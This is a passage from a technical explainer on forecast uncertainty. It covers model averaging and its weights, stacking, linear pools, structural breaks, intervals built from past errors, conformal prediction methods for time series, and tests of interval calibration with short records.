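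Under the reference scenario, the ten models gave an average price for 1986 of about $39 a barrel. The spread among them implied a 90% range of $27 to $51, but the actual price was about $13. Draper cites an estimate that governments and companies invested about $500 billion in the early 1980s based on forecasts like these.

The range of $27 to $51 reflected differences between models, but it left out the other eleven scenarios and the error each model would make even under the right scenario. Draper included both. He gave the reference scenario a probability of 0.32, six others 0.08 each and the remaining five 0.04 each, according to how many unusual conditions each required. He weighted the ten models equally within each scenario. The group had not estimated the models' own prediction errors, so he assumed a standard deviation of 25% of each forecast. He then simulated 100,000 prices from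 the mixture.

| Forecast for 1986 | 5% point | Median | 95% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference scenario, ten models | $27 | $39 | $51 |
| All scenarios, with prediction error | $20 | $39 | $92 |

The variance of the wider distribution was 895, with 354 from differences between scenarios, 363 from differences between models within a scenario, and 178 from prediction error. The original range included only the differences between models within a scenario. A plug-in interval from one model under one scenario would include only the prediction error, about 20% of the total variance.

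The actual price was still below $14, the 1% point of the widened distribution. Most of the widening was upward, but the price fell. Two scenarios in which OPEC, the main group of oil-exporting countries, suddenly lost production capacity had average forecasts of $82 and $121. Their combined probability was 8%, but they account for about three quarters of the scenario and model variance. They raised the upper limit by $41, while the lower limit fell by $7.

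Draper argues that the wider distribution would still have led to better decisions. Its density at $13 was 1/18 of its peak, so that price was unlikely but possible, whereas $13 was more than three standard deviations below the centre of the original range. He adds that all the necessary information was available in 1980, but he chose the scenario probabilities and the 25% after the price was known. Other probabilities he tried gave similar results. The case is strong evidence that conditioning on one scenario made the interval too narrow, but weaker evidence that averaging would have produced a calibrated one.

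### Problems with the weights

The weights depend on prior choices that barely affect each model's forecasts. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a parameter whose estimate is likely to be between −1 and 1, with a normal prior centred on 0. Raising the prior's standard deviation from 10 to 100 leaves the estimate almost unchanged, because both priors are practically flat over that range. But it divides the model's weight relative to the other models by about 10, because the wider prior spreads probability over many more values. The same change to the slowdown model in the growth example would shift the weights from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.94 and 0.06, and reduce the combined standard deviation from 0.83 to 0.71.

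The true model may also be missing from the list, which gives it a prior probability of zero that no data can raise. Including every possible model is not feasible, because even for ten yes-or-no observations the set of all models has more than 1,000 dimensions. Draper considers reserving some probability for "other", but sees no way to decide how much to reserve or what forecasts "other" should make. He recommends including plausible models whose forecasts differ substantially.

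When no model on the list is true, the weights also tend to concentrate on one of them as the record grows. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1, and eight candidates with the same standard deviation and whole-number means from 1 to 8. If 40 observations average exactly 3.4, the candidate with mean 3 gets 98% of the weight and the one with mean 4 gets the rest, so averaging the models amounts to choosing a single wrong one.

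This can happen with influential models too. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) re-examined nine versions of a model of the economy that central banks use as a starting point. One version had a probability of 0.99. They then drew 1,000 artificial records by resampling blocks of the data and recomputed the probabilities. In 35% of these records one version had a probability above 0.99, but it was not always the same one, and five different versions reached that level. The original 0.99 was therefore weak evidence about which version was best.

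Their mathematical analysis shows that such overconfidence is most likely when the models are very different, when they are flexible in different ways, and when they underestimate the variability of the data. This complicates Draper's advice, because a forecaster needs a few widely separated models to represent the range of possible futures, but such models also make the weights most erratic. Where possible, Draper, like Yao and colleagues, would rather build one larger model that contains the candidates as special cases. Müller and Watson do this for the stationary series and the random walk with their persistence parameter d.

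Riha et al. (2026), in *To select or not to select*, offer some support for using the larger model. They took one model that included an effect and one that left it out, and compared selecting between the two, averaging them and keeping the larger one. The larger model could overfit when the true effect was small, but it had the best expected performance over the range of effects they considered. Selecting it only when the evidence exceeded a threshold led to larger losses. They rely on priors that keep the larger model from overfitting, and a forecaster with a short record would need such priors too.

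### Stacking

Stacking chooses weights for how well the mixture predicts, without asking which model is true. Yao and colleagues describe it as follows:

1. Leave out one observation, fit each model to the rest, and record the probability density that each model gives to the missing value.
2. Repeat this for every observation.
3. Choose weights, positive or zero and adding up to 1, that maximise the average logarithm of the mixture's density at the missing values.

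For time series, the natural version of stacking scores only forecasts made from earlier data. In the example with a true mean of 3.4, stacking on a long record gives roughly 60% of the weight to the candidate with mean 3 and 40% to the one with mean 4. The mixture is centred correctly but slightly too wide. Stacking is also insensitive to flat priors, and adding a second copy of a model doesn't change the combined forecast. In Bayesian averaging with equal prior probabilities, a duplicated model gets a double share of the prior probability.

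*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) recommends stacking for a system in which a language model writes the candidate statistical models, because there is no reason to expect any of them to be true. The same could be said of the candidate equations a forecaster fits to an economic series.

Short records are a problem for stacking too. Yao and colleagues found that the leave-one-out scores were unreliable with fewer than about five observations per parameter, so 40 observations would be enough for about eight parameters. The forecast horizon is a more serious problem, because a 40-year record contains many one-year forecasts to score but no 40-year forecast with 40 years of data behind it. The weights therefore depend on accuracy one year ahead, where the stationary and random walk models gave almost identical forecasts, and provide little evidence about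 which model is better at the horizon where they differ.

### Why a pool of good forecasts is too wide

A forecaster can also combine distributions from different experts or institutions by taking a weighted average, known as a linear pool. The formula is the same as for model averaging, but the weights don't have to be probabilities that a model is true. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) proves that if the individual forecasts have the right spread and are not identical, the pool is too wide.

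Suppose an outcome is the sum of three independent parts, each with a variance of 1. Anna knows the first part, Ben knows the second, and nobody knows the third. Each makes a forecast centred on the part they know, with a variance of 2, which is correct given what they know. An equal pool of the two forecasts has an average variance of 2.5, because the difference between their centres adds 0.5 on average. But the midpoint between the two centres is a better point forecast than either one, with a mean squared error of 1.5. The pool's variance should therefore be 1.5 rather than 2.5, and its 95% intervals cover about 98% of outcomes.

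The gap of 1.0 is twice the 0.5 that came from the difference between the forecasts. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves this relation for a whole family of scoring measures. It also shows that averaging the forecasts' quantiles instead of their probabilities produces a narrower combined forecast that is still underconfident.

Model averaging does not always give intervals that are too wide. In the growth example, the two models use the same record and at most one of them is right, so the gap between their forecasts is real uncertainty. Anna and Ben, by contrast, are both right, and their forecasts differ because each has information the other lacks. Draper similarly says that combining forecasts reduces uncertainty only if all of them are unbiased.

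Pooling often works in practice because individual forecasts tend to be too narrow, and the pooled forecast is wider. When pooling doesn't work, Gneiting and Ranjan suggest rescaling the spread of each forecast before pooling, or passing the pooled probabilities through a flexible curve. Both methods need past forecasts to estimate the correction.

Estimating the weights for a combination of models adds error, which equal weights avoid. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews 50 years of work and reports that simple averages of point forecasts often do better than sophisticated weighting schemes that should beat them in theory. Combinations have also done well in large comparisons and forecasting competitions. A forecaster with 40 observations and a few reasonable models therefore has good reason to start with equal weights, provided the models really differ.

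### When the average shifts

All of these methods assume that the process behind the record will continue, but structural change can break that assumption during the record or after it. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2004) cites a study by Stock and Watson that found signs of instability in most of a large set of macroeconomic series.

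Suppose average growth fell halfway through the 40-year record and will stay at its new rate. The overall average is still 2.0 log points and the overall standard deviation 3.0, so a forecaster who ignores the change reports the same 95% interval as before. If average growth fell from 2.5 to 1.5 log points a year, the forecast for the next 40 years is 20 log points too high. The table shows the interval's coverage for falls of different sizes, and the chance that a 5% significance test would detect the fall if the forecaster knew when it happened.

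| Fall in average growth, log points a year | Coverage of the nominal 95% interval | Chance of detecting the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | n/a |
| 1 | 90% | about 20% |
| 2 | 70% | about 60% |
| 3 | 40% | about 95% |

The test would usually catch the largest fall. A fall of 2 points is more dangerous because it makes the interval much less reliable and the test would miss it about 40% of the time. Detection would be even harder if the date of the fall were unknown.

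Discarding the first 20 years would centre the forecast correctly, but the average of the remaining 20 is less precise. The standard deviation of the 40-year forecast error rises from 26.8 to 32.9 log points, and the 95% interval becomes about 27% wider. Discarding the older data lowers the mean squared error only if growth fell by more than about 0.95 points. That threshold is also the standard error of the difference between the two 20-year averages, so the record gives a poor indication of whether growth fell by enough.

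### Methods that adapt

A rolling window uses only the most recent observations, and its length determines how quickly the forecast adapts. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) considers a series of 500 observations whose mean shifts after the first 250. A window of 500 gives an estimate halfway between the old and new means, which adds a quarter of the squared shift to the expected loss. The method compares the estimates from long and short windows and drops the long window if the added loss exceeds a threshold. A larger threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real shifts.

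Simulations in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) suggest that guarding against change can add little error when nothing has changed. The models forecast from factors estimated from the data. Choosing the window by its expected forecast loss gave errors close to those from the full sample when there was no change. When there was a sudden or gradual change, it cut the root mean squared error relative to the full-sample forecast by at least 0.28. Both studies had far more data than 40 annual figures, and with only 40 the choice of window would itself be noisy.

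Other methods adapt without a formal window. *SynForecast* (2026) describes a test on 300 artificial monthly series of 144 observations, each in two versions that were identical except for a single jump in level. Three methods forecast the last 18 months:

- Seasonal naive, which repeats the last year's values, was unaffected unless the jump came within that year.
- Automatic exponential smoothing used the whole record and paid a small price for any jump at least six months before the forecast.
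- A neural network that saw only the last 18 months was almost unaffected by earlier jumps, but did badly when the jump fell inside its window.

Forecasts adjust more easily to a jump in level than to a shift in growth. A random walk forecast moves to the new level immediately, but it adjusts much more slowly to a new growth rate, because the estimated drift is an average over the whole record.

Recent forecasts can be poor even if the average has not moved. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018), a review, notes that forecast losses can change because the shocks have become larger or smaller, and that a forecaster need not abandon the model in that case. Larger shocks call for a wider interval around the same point forecast.

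### Methods that model breaks

If a break has already happened and its date is known, the forecaster can include it in the model. Katz (2026), in *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention*, did this for the shares of Airbnb bookings made at different lead times during the COVID-19 pandemic. The model estimates which shares rose or fell, by how much, and how quickly, and carries the change into the forecast. Its nominal 80% intervals covered 79.6% of outcomes, compared with 66.1% for a simpler model that gave separate effects to particular periods.

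The advantage depended on the shape of the change. The lengths of guests' stays partly returned to their earlier pattern, and for these, coverage was 85.7% with Katz's model and 83.0% with the simpler one. The simpler model gave better point forecasts in the region with the strongest reversal. A model with a one-way transition is a good choice only if the forecaster has reason to think the change will last.

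Breaks that have not yet happened require a model of how often they occur and how large they are. Pesaran and colleagues divide the record into regimes, each with its own parameters, and assume that the parameters of all regimes come from a common distribution. They then simulate the future:

1. In each future period, the series stays in its current regime or breaks, with a probability estimated from the lengths of past regimes.
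2. After a break, draw new parameters from the common distribution, whose centre and spread depend on the past regimes.
3. Generate the next value from the current parameters and continue up to the horizon.
4. Repeat the simulation for different numbers of past breaks, and average the results with Bayesian weights.

Older regimes remain useful here because they show how different a new regime might be. The method forecast American Treasury bill rates better than alternatives that ignored breaks, particularly at long horizons. Interest rates have moved between very different levels, so they are a favourable case for such a model.

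For the growth example, suppose there is a 1 in 40 chance each year that average growth moves to a new value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 1.0. The chance of at least one break in 40 years is 64%. Allowing for these breaks raises the standard deviation of the 40-year forecast error from 26.8 to about 32.6 log points, and widens the 95% interval for the level from 1.3 to 3.8 times today's level to roughly 1.2 to 4.3 times. But if the 1 in 40 estimate comes from seeing one break in 40 years, the record is compatible with an annual chance anywhere from under 0.1% to about 13%. The record gives even less information about the size of the next break, since it contains only one example.

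## Building intervals from past forecast errors

The methods so far derive an interval's width from a model and then widen it for what the model leaves out. A forecaster can also set the width directly from the errors the same forecasting method made in the past. Lee and Scholtes trace this idea to Williams and Goodman, who proposed it in 1971. In their procedure, as Gardner (1988) describes it, the forecaster fits a model to the early part of a series, forecasts from the end of that part, and records the errors, then refits the model with one more observation and repeats these steps until the data run out. Gardner called the procedure so tedious that nobody seemed to have reported using it since 1971, but a computer now does the work in seconds.

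In a rolling-origin test, forecasters make forecasts from successive past dates, using only the data available at each date. The errors differ from residuals because the model was not fitted to the outcomes being forecast. They therefore combine noise, parameter error and model error, which the forecaster does not need to separate, but they cannot reflect future structural changes.

If the forecaster fits the model to w observations at a time and forecasts h periods ahead, a record of T observations gives T − h − w + 1 errors. Lee and Scholtes turn these errors into an interval in two ways:

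- They add the average past error to the point forecast, then go up and down by z times the standard deviation of the errors. Adding the average corrects a bias. If past forecasts were 5 units too low on average, the whole interval moves up by 5.
- They add two quantiles of the past errors, such as the 10% and 90% quantiles, to the point forecast. This avoids assuming normal errors but takes more of them.

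The window length w stays fixed as the test moves forward. If the window grew, early forecasts would use less data than later ones, and the list would mix errors of different typical sizes.

### How well this protects against a wrong model

Lee and Scholtes simulated series of 120 observations, with w = 30, and computed nominal 80% intervals. The table shows their coverage ten periods ahead. The last column is for intervals built from the average and standard deviation of the past errors.

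| True process | Forecaster's model | Plug-in interval | Interval from past errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), φ = 0.85 | AR(1) | 74% | 74% |
| AR(1), φ = 0.85 | Random walk | 92% | 77% |
| Random walk | AR(1) | 67% | 73% |
| AR(1), φ = 0.85 | AR(1) with a constant bias | 69% | 75% |

Intervals built from past errors had no advantage over plug-in intervals when the model was right. When the model was wrong, their coverage stayed between 73% and 77%, while that of the plug-in intervals ranged from 67% to 92%. Correcting a bias helped most one period ahead, where the plug-in intervals covered 59% of outcomes and the intervals from past errors covered 79%.

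Coverage at ten periods still fell short of 80% in every row. Each simulated series gave 81 ten-period errors, but neighbouring errors overlap heavily, so they hold much less information than 81 independent ones. Lee and Scholtes concluded that a forecaster needs at least about 120 observations for horizons up to ten. With that many, they found windows of 20 to 30 observations best. Shorter windows leave more errors for building the interval but produce worse forecasts.

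Another test of the method used monthly real exchange rates (adjusted for price levels) between the dollar and nine other currencies. Economists disagree about whether these rates return to an average, so both an AR(1) and a random walk are reasonable models. The coverage of the plug-in intervals depended heavily on the model and the country, but the intervals from past errors had similar coverage under both models.

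The main drawback is that an interval built this way is equally wide in calm and turbulent months, so its width can be right on average but too large or too small in most months.

### Ranking the errors by hand

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from a ranked list of past forecast errors, with an exact rule for choosing the error to use. The simplest version is split conformal prediction:

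1. Divide the record into a fitting part and a later calibration part.
2. Fit the model to the fitting part only.
3. Forecast each value in the calibration part and record the size of the error, ignoring its sign. Call the number of errors n.
4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
5. Multiply n + 1 by the nominal level and round up to a whole number, k.
6. Go up and down from the new point forecast by the k-th smallest error. If k is larger than n, the only valid interval is infinitely wide.

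Suppose the baker has nine calibration days, and the forecasts were off by these numbers of bagels:

55, 7, 103, 28, 131, 64, 12, 85, 40

From smallest to largest, the nine errors are 7, 12, 28, 40, 55, 64, 85, 103 and 131. For an 80% interval, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest error is 103. With a point forecast of 500, the interval runs from 397 to 603. For a 90% interval, k is 9, which gives a range of 369 to 631. For a 95% interval, 10 × 0.95 is 9.5, which rounds up to 10. There is no tenth error, so the baker cannot give a finite 95% interval.

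Gibbs and Candès (2021) explain why the rule works in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. If all orderings of the nine past errors and tomorrow's error are equally likely, tomorrow's error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It is no larger than 103 exactly when it is among the eight smallest of the ten, which has probability 8/10.

Errors are exchangeable if all their orderings are equally likely, as they are for independent draws from a single distribution. Under exchangeability, the coverage is at least the nominal level for any model, any shape of error distribution and any number of calibration errors. A bad model makes large errors, so its interval is wide.

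The rule also sets a minimum number of past errors. The largest of n errors gives coverage of n/(n + 1), so a 90% interval needs at least 9 errors (Manokhin, 2026, *pyconformal*). A 95% interval needs 19, and a 99% interval needs 99. If the forecaster wants separate limits for errors above and below the forecast, with a 2.5% chance of a miss on each side, a 95% interval needs 39.

Even an exact coverage guarantee is an average over all the calibration lists the forecaster might have drawn, and any single list may contain unusually small errors that make the interval too narrow. With 19 errors, the 95% interval uses the largest. Its true coverage is below 90% if all 19 errors are among the smallest 90% that the process can produce, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%.

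The guarantee also holds only on average across circumstances. *Conformal prediction for time series* (Xu and Xie, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who reports an interval for a patient's blood pressure. The interval may have the right coverage across patients of all ages but the wrong coverage for that patient.

### Why a time series breaks the guarantee

Forecast errors in a time series often come in runs, so their possible orderings are not equally likely. In *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series*, Xu and Xie (2022) forecast solar radiation in Atlanta one step ahead and found that the errors were skewed and strongly correlated with the ones just before them. After several large errors, the next one is likely to be large too, so it is not equally likely to take every rank among the past errors.

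The typical size of the errors can also change. If the calibration list is long and its errors are normally distributed, but the standard deviation of new errors then doubles, a nominal 90% interval will cover only about 59% of outcomes until new errors replace the old ones. Refitting the model as data arrive can also cause problems, because errors from different fits may have different distributions.

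For forecasts more than one period ahead, successive errors also overlap, as neighbouring 25-year windows would in Müller and Watson's data. The errors are therefore correlated even if the shocks are independent and the model is correct.

### What forty years can supply

Suppose the forecaster fits the model to 20 years at a time from the series of 40 annual growth rates. The first ten-year forecast starts at the end of year 20 and covers years 21 to 30, and the last starts at the end of year 30 and covers years 31 to 40. This gives eleven ten-year errors, but only the first and last cover periods that don't overlap each other.

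| Years ahead | Past errors | Errors that do not overlap | Highest nominal level if all errors counted fully | Highest level from errors that do not overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 16 | 4 | 94% | 80% |
| 10 | 11 | 2 | 92% | 67% |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | none | none |

With eleven errors, the conformal rule can give a finite 90% interval for the ten-year forecast by using the largest error. The coverage would be 11/12, or 92%, if the errors were exchangeable, but 2/3 if only the two separate errors carried information. The actual coverage is probably between these figures, but the record is too short to determine where.

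Starting earlier gives more past errors to work with but makes each forecast less accurate. A ten-year fitting window gives 21 ten-year errors, three of them without overlap, but the forecaster then estimates each drift from only ten years of growth. Under the formula for a random walk with estimated drift, the standard deviation of those errors is 26% larger than for the error of a forecast based on all 40 years. With a 20-year window, it is about 10% larger. The interval would therefore be somewhat too wide, unless the forecaster also discards the older data when making the final forecast.

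There are no past errors for forecasts 40 years ahead, the same problem that limits stacking. Collecting 19 separate 40-year errors after a 20-year start would take 780 years of data. The forecaster therefore has to rely on a model, and past errors are useful mainly for checking that model one or two years ahead. At those short horizons, the 20 past errors are just enough for a 95% interval, and the largest of them would set its width.

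### Adapting the list to a time series

The simplest adaptation keeps a separate list of errors for each horizon. The forecaster ranks the three-month errors to get the three-month interval and the twelve-month errors to get the twelve-month one. The intervals then widen with the horizon by as much as past errors did, and the forecaster needs no formula for how shocks accumulate. Wang and Girolimetto (2026) note in *conformalForecast*, which describes a package for the statistical language R, that the error of a twelve-month forecast can join the list only twelve months after the forecast is made. The lists for longer horizons are therefore shorter, and their newest entries are older.

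A forecaster who thinks recent errors are more relevant can give them more weight in the ranking. If the weights are fixed in advance, the loss of coverage has an upper limit that depends on how much the statistical behaviour of the whole series would change if the new error swapped places with an old one. The loss is small if old and new errors behave alike. Weighting does not eliminate the loss, however, and putting less weight on old errors reduces the effective number of errors, which may already be too few.

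#### Resampled ensembles

Holding data back for calibration is expensive when the record is short. The method that Xu and Xie proposed in 2020, called EnbPI, avoids it by fitting many models to resampled data:

1. Draw many random resamples of the record, and fit the model to each.
2. For each past date, average the predictions of only those models whose resample happened to leave that date out. The gap between this average and the actual value is a leave-one-out error.
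3. For a new date, average the predictions of all the models, and add two quantiles of the leave-one-out errors. Of all the pairs of quantiles that enclose the right share of errors, use the pair that gives the narrowest interval.
4. When an outcome arrives, add its error to the list and drop the oldest. The models stay as they are.

Leave-one-out methods use every observation both to fit the models and to measure their errors, so 40 years give 40 errors instead of 20. But the leave-one-out error for 1990 comes from models fitted partly to later years. It is therefore not a true forecast error, as it would be in a rolling-origin test, and it may be too small if the process has changed. Intervals issued together for several periods ahead also all have the same width.

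Xu and Xie replace exchangeability with two other conditions. In the basic version, the true errors must be independent draws from one distribution over the length of the record, and the fitted model must be close to the true relationship. Extensions allow dependence that fades with time. Their limit on the loss of coverage includes the term √(ln(16T)/T). With a stated probability, the gap between the observed distribution of the true errors and the real one is no larger than this term. At T = 40 the term is 0.40, or 40 percentage points, and the probability is only 60%. At T = 1,000 the term is still 0.10. The theory therefore shows that the method works in long records but gives no useful assurance for short ones.

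#### Modelling the errors themselves

If forecast errors are correlated over time, recent errors help predict the next one. SPCI, the method in Xu and Xie's 2022 paper, uses a second model to estimate the quantiles of the next error from the last few. The model is a quantile random forest, which averages over many decision trees. The interval widens after a run of large errors and narrows after a run of small ones.

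In tests with a 90% target, SPCI's intervals for wind speed were narrower than EnbPI's, with an average width of 2.65 against 6.38, and covered 95% of outcomes against 93%. For solar radiation, the widths were nearly equal, at 47.6 for SPCI and 49.0 for EnbPI, and coverage was 91% and 88%. SPCI covered 89% of outcomes in simulated series with a drifting relationship and 87% in those with sudden changes.

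The proof that coverage approaches the nominal level requires the record to grow without limit and the dependence between errors to fade as the time between them increases. A forecaster who has 40 errors and uses the previous ten as inputs for each prediction has only 30 examples from which to learn how the 5% and 95% quantiles move. One or two of those examples lie beyond each quantile.

### Adaptive conformal inference

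Gibbs and Candès took a different route. They leave the list of errors alone and adjust the level at which they read it, according to whether recent intervals hit or missed. Let α be the target miss rate, such as 0.1 for a 90% interval, and αₜ the working miss rate in period t, which determines how far up the list the forecaster reads. After each outcome the forecaster updates it:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

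Here errₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it did not, and γ is a step size, which Gibbs and Candès set to 0.005. With a target miss rate of 0.1, a miss lowers the working rate from 0.1 to 0.0955, which slightly widens the next interval. A hit raises the rate by 0.0005, which slightly narrows the next interval. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the working rate stays level on average only when one interval in ten misses. If the working rate falls below zero, the interval becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss.

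They tested this on the volatility of 12 stocks, measured by squared daily returns, using a standard volatility model refitted to the latest 1,250 trading days. For each day, they computed the coverage over the surrounding 500 days. With a fixed working rate, the coverage for some stocks strayed far from 90%, and the intervals for the mortgage company Fannie Mae failed during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rule, the 500-day coverage stayed about as close to 90% as it would if each interval had an independent 10% chance of missing.

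The method comes with a guarantee that requires no assumption about the data, not even exchangeability. Over T periods, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

where α₁ is the starting value of the working rate. With α₁ = 0.1, γ = 0.005 and T = 40, this is 0.905/0.2, or about 4.5. A share of misses lies between 0 and 1, so it can never differ from 0.1 by more than 0.9. The bound is therefore empty for a 40-year record, and it remains empty up to T = 201. Bringing the share of misses to within five percentage points of the target takes 3,620 periods, or about ten years of daily data.

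The step is so small that if the errors suddenly became much larger, 23 intervals in a row could miss before the working rate fell below zero. Those 23 misses would cover more than half of a 40-year record.

A larger step shrinks the bound but makes the working rate drop further after each miss. With γ = 0.5 and T = 40, the bound is 0.07, but a single miss takes the working rate from 0.1 to −0.35. Each hit adds back only 0.05, so the next seven intervals are infinitely wide. The forecaster would meet the target by alternating between informative intervals and intervals that contain every possible value.

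The guarantee also covers only the long-run share of misses, not any particular period, and it applies one period ahead. According to Wang and Girolimetto, nobody has established a guarantee for the version that forecasters use at longer horizons. Related methods that adjust the width directly have long-run guarantees at each horizon, if the errors are bounded and the correction grows strong enough. Long-run coverage is a weak basis for choosing among them. In *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran 343 settings of one such method on the same simulated forecasts. All covered between 90.1% and 90.9% of outcomes, but their average widths differed.

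A small change to the rule in software can break the guarantee. Manokhin found that two popular packages, MAPIE and TorchCP, keep the working rate between 0 and 1 so that the interval never becomes infinite. He ran the MAPIE version on three artificial drifting sequences with a target miss rate of 10%, for which the theorem allows at most 10.6%. It missed 14%, 20% and 33% of the time, while the original rule missed 10.1%. On stable data the two versions gave nearly the same results, so ordinary tests would not reveal the fault.

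### Tests on real series in 2026

In *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, Sabashvili (2026) compared eight kinds of interval on more than 3,000 monthly sales series from several countries and from industries including fashion, restaurants and electronics. He forecast each series 12 months ahead with automatically chosen ARIMA models, set a 90% coverage target, and left every method at its default settings.

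Five of the eight methods reached 90% coverage, including split conformal with a separate list of past errors for each horizon, the adaptive rule of Gibbs and Candès, and the ordinary ARIMA formula with normal errors. EnbPI, SPCI and the conformal option in Nixtla's statsforecast library fell short, SPCI by the most. On the interval score, which penalizes both width and misses, the separate lists ranked first, the ARIMA formula second and the adaptive rule third.

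The differences among these three were small, and Sabashvili found no statistically significant gap until he added more series. For a forecaster with one monthly series and a sensible ARIMA model, the conformal step is therefore a modest improvement on the formula. It may help more when the model is badly chosen, but a benchmark with automatic model selection tests that only in part.

#### Default settings that use two errors

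Manokhin's audit suggests one reason why the statsforecast intervals failed. By default, the library collects only two past errors for each horizon. The larger of two exchangeable errors covers the next one with a probability of 2/3, so no finite 90% interval is valid. The library still returns one without a warning, using the ordinary 90th percentile of the two errors. This percentile is slightly below the larger error, which lowers the coverage to about 63%.

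Manokhin then tested three public series: daily births in the United States, daily flow of the Saugeen River in Canada, and hourly electricity demand in Victoria, Australia. From each of 1,500 successive dates, he forecast 7 days ahead, or 24 hours for electricity, by repeating the latest value or seasonal pattern. He gave the same point forecasts to statsforecast and to his own package, which ranks all the errors known at the time, separately for each horizon. The table shows the coverage of nominal 90% intervals, with median width in brackets in the units of each series.

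| Series | statsforecast, 2 errors (default) | statsforecast, 10 errors | Separate lists, all known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| US births | 61% (518) | 81% (890) | 91% (1,234) |
| Saugeen River | 66% (10.7) | 79% (29.0) | 91% (74.8) |
| Victoria electricity | 65% (1,015) | 82% (1,839) | 91% (2,393) |

Ten errors would be enough for a valid 90% interval if the library used the largest one, but the percentile it computes is just above the second largest, so coverage is about 80%. The separate lists reached the target coverage with intervals 2.4 to 7 times as wide as the default ones. A user who compared only the widths would have preferred the default intervals, which looked precise because they were based on very little data.

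The test was small, with three series and very simple forecasts, and Manokhin wrote the package that did best. But the shortfall of the default settings matches what we would expect from the rank argument, and he found nearly the same coverage, 63% to 65%, on 4,000 artificial series for which exchangeability holds. He also points out that nothing guarantees the 91% coverage observed on the real series, because the errors are not exchangeable. When he kept only the latest 200 errors per horizon, coverage was 88% to 90%.

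#### When local methods win

Jin, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval-Corrected Conformal Prediction for Time Series*, report a different ranking. They used four sets of hourly or half-hourly series on air pollution, solar radiation, wind power and electricity, with 3,444 to 35,064 observations per series. They trained two kinds of neural network on the first 40% of each series, calibrated on the next 40% and tested on the last 20%, again with a 90% target.

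EnbPI's coverage was again below the target, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points. But SPCI, the worst performer on the monthly sales series, was never more than 2 points below the target, and on one set it was 4 points above. Plain split conformal prediction also had good coverage, between 89.5% and 95.3%, but it did poorly on the interval score because its intervals had the same width in all conditions.

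The method that Jin and colleagues propose looks for past situations similar to the present one. It works in three steps:

1. Find the 64 past forecasts whose circumstances most resemble the current ones, and collect their errors.
2. Use the quantiles of these errors to set separate distances above and below the point forecast.
3. Check on the calibration data how much too narrow or too wide such intervals have been, and multiply both distances by a correction factor chosen with the conformal ranking rule.

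This method achieved at least 90% coverage on all four datasets, and its interval score was the best or tied for the best. It scored 92 for air pollution and 26 for solar radiation, compared with 113 and 63 for plain split conformal prediction. The scores improved mostly because the misses were smaller. For solar radiation, the intervals were about 21 times as wide for the tenth of forecasts with the largest errors as for the tenth with the smallest, while plain split conformal prediction gave both groups the same width.

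The two rankings probably differ because of the data. The smallest set that Jin and colleagues used provided more than 1,300 errors for calibration, enough to learn when forecasts tend to go wrong. Solar radiation errors also follow an obvious pattern, since radiation at midnight is easy to forecast. A monthly series yields twelve new errors a year, and an annual series yields one. A 40-year annual record cannot contain 64 similar situations, and it provides little data for fitting a model of the errors. For short records, the plain list of errors for each horizon is the better choice if it is long enough to support the stated level.

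## Checking whether intervals are calibrated

A forecaster can check intervals from any method by comparing them with what happened, starting with a rolling-origin test. One-period-ahead forecasts are the easiest to judge because their outcomes do not overlap. For each one, the forecaster records 0 if the outcome fell inside the interval and 1 if it missed. With the same 20-year fitting window as before, the growth series gives 20 results, and getting 40 would take a 60-year record.

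### Counting the misses

If 95% intervals are calibrated and the misses are independent, each forecast has a 5% chance of a miss, and the number of misses follows the binomial distribution. In 40 forecasts there are two misses on average. The chance of none is 13%, and the chance of five or more is 4.8%. A forecaster who rejects the intervals after five or more misses will therefore reject calibrated ones about one time in 20.

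The standard formal version comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. With m misses in n forecasts and a stated miss rate p, the test statistic is

2 × [(n − m) ln((1 − m/n)/(1 − p)) + m ln((m/n)/p)]

The likelihood ratio statistic for coverage is zero when the observed miss rate equals the intended rate p, and it grows as the two rates diverge. In long records, it exceeds 3.84 for correct intervals only 5% of the time. That threshold is unreliable in short records: with 40 forecasts, it rejects correct 95% intervals about 14% of the time. Five misses give 3.41, which passes, but no misses give 4.10 (taking 0 ln 0 as 0), which fails, even though correct intervals produce no misses 13% of the time. With so few forecasts, it is better to calculate the probabilities directly from the binomial distribution.

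Low power is a harder problem. A test's power is the chance that it rejects intervals that are wrong. The table's cutoff for rejection is the smallest number of misses that correct 95% intervals would reach no more than 5% of the time.

| Forecasts | Reject at | True coverage 90% | True coverage 87% | True coverage 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 misses | 13% | 26% | 59% |
| 40 | 5 misses | 37% | 61% | 92% |
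| 100 | 10 misses | 55% | 85% | over 99% |

If 95% intervals cover only 87% of outcomes, they miss more than twice as often as they should, but checking 40 forecasts would reveal the problem only 61% of the time, and checking the 20 from the growth series only 26%. Counting misses from 95% intervals is even less useful for showing that intervals are too wide, since it would not be unusual for correct intervals to contain all 40 outcomes. An 80% interval is better for this, because correct ones would miss three times or fewer in 40 forecasts only about 3% of the time.

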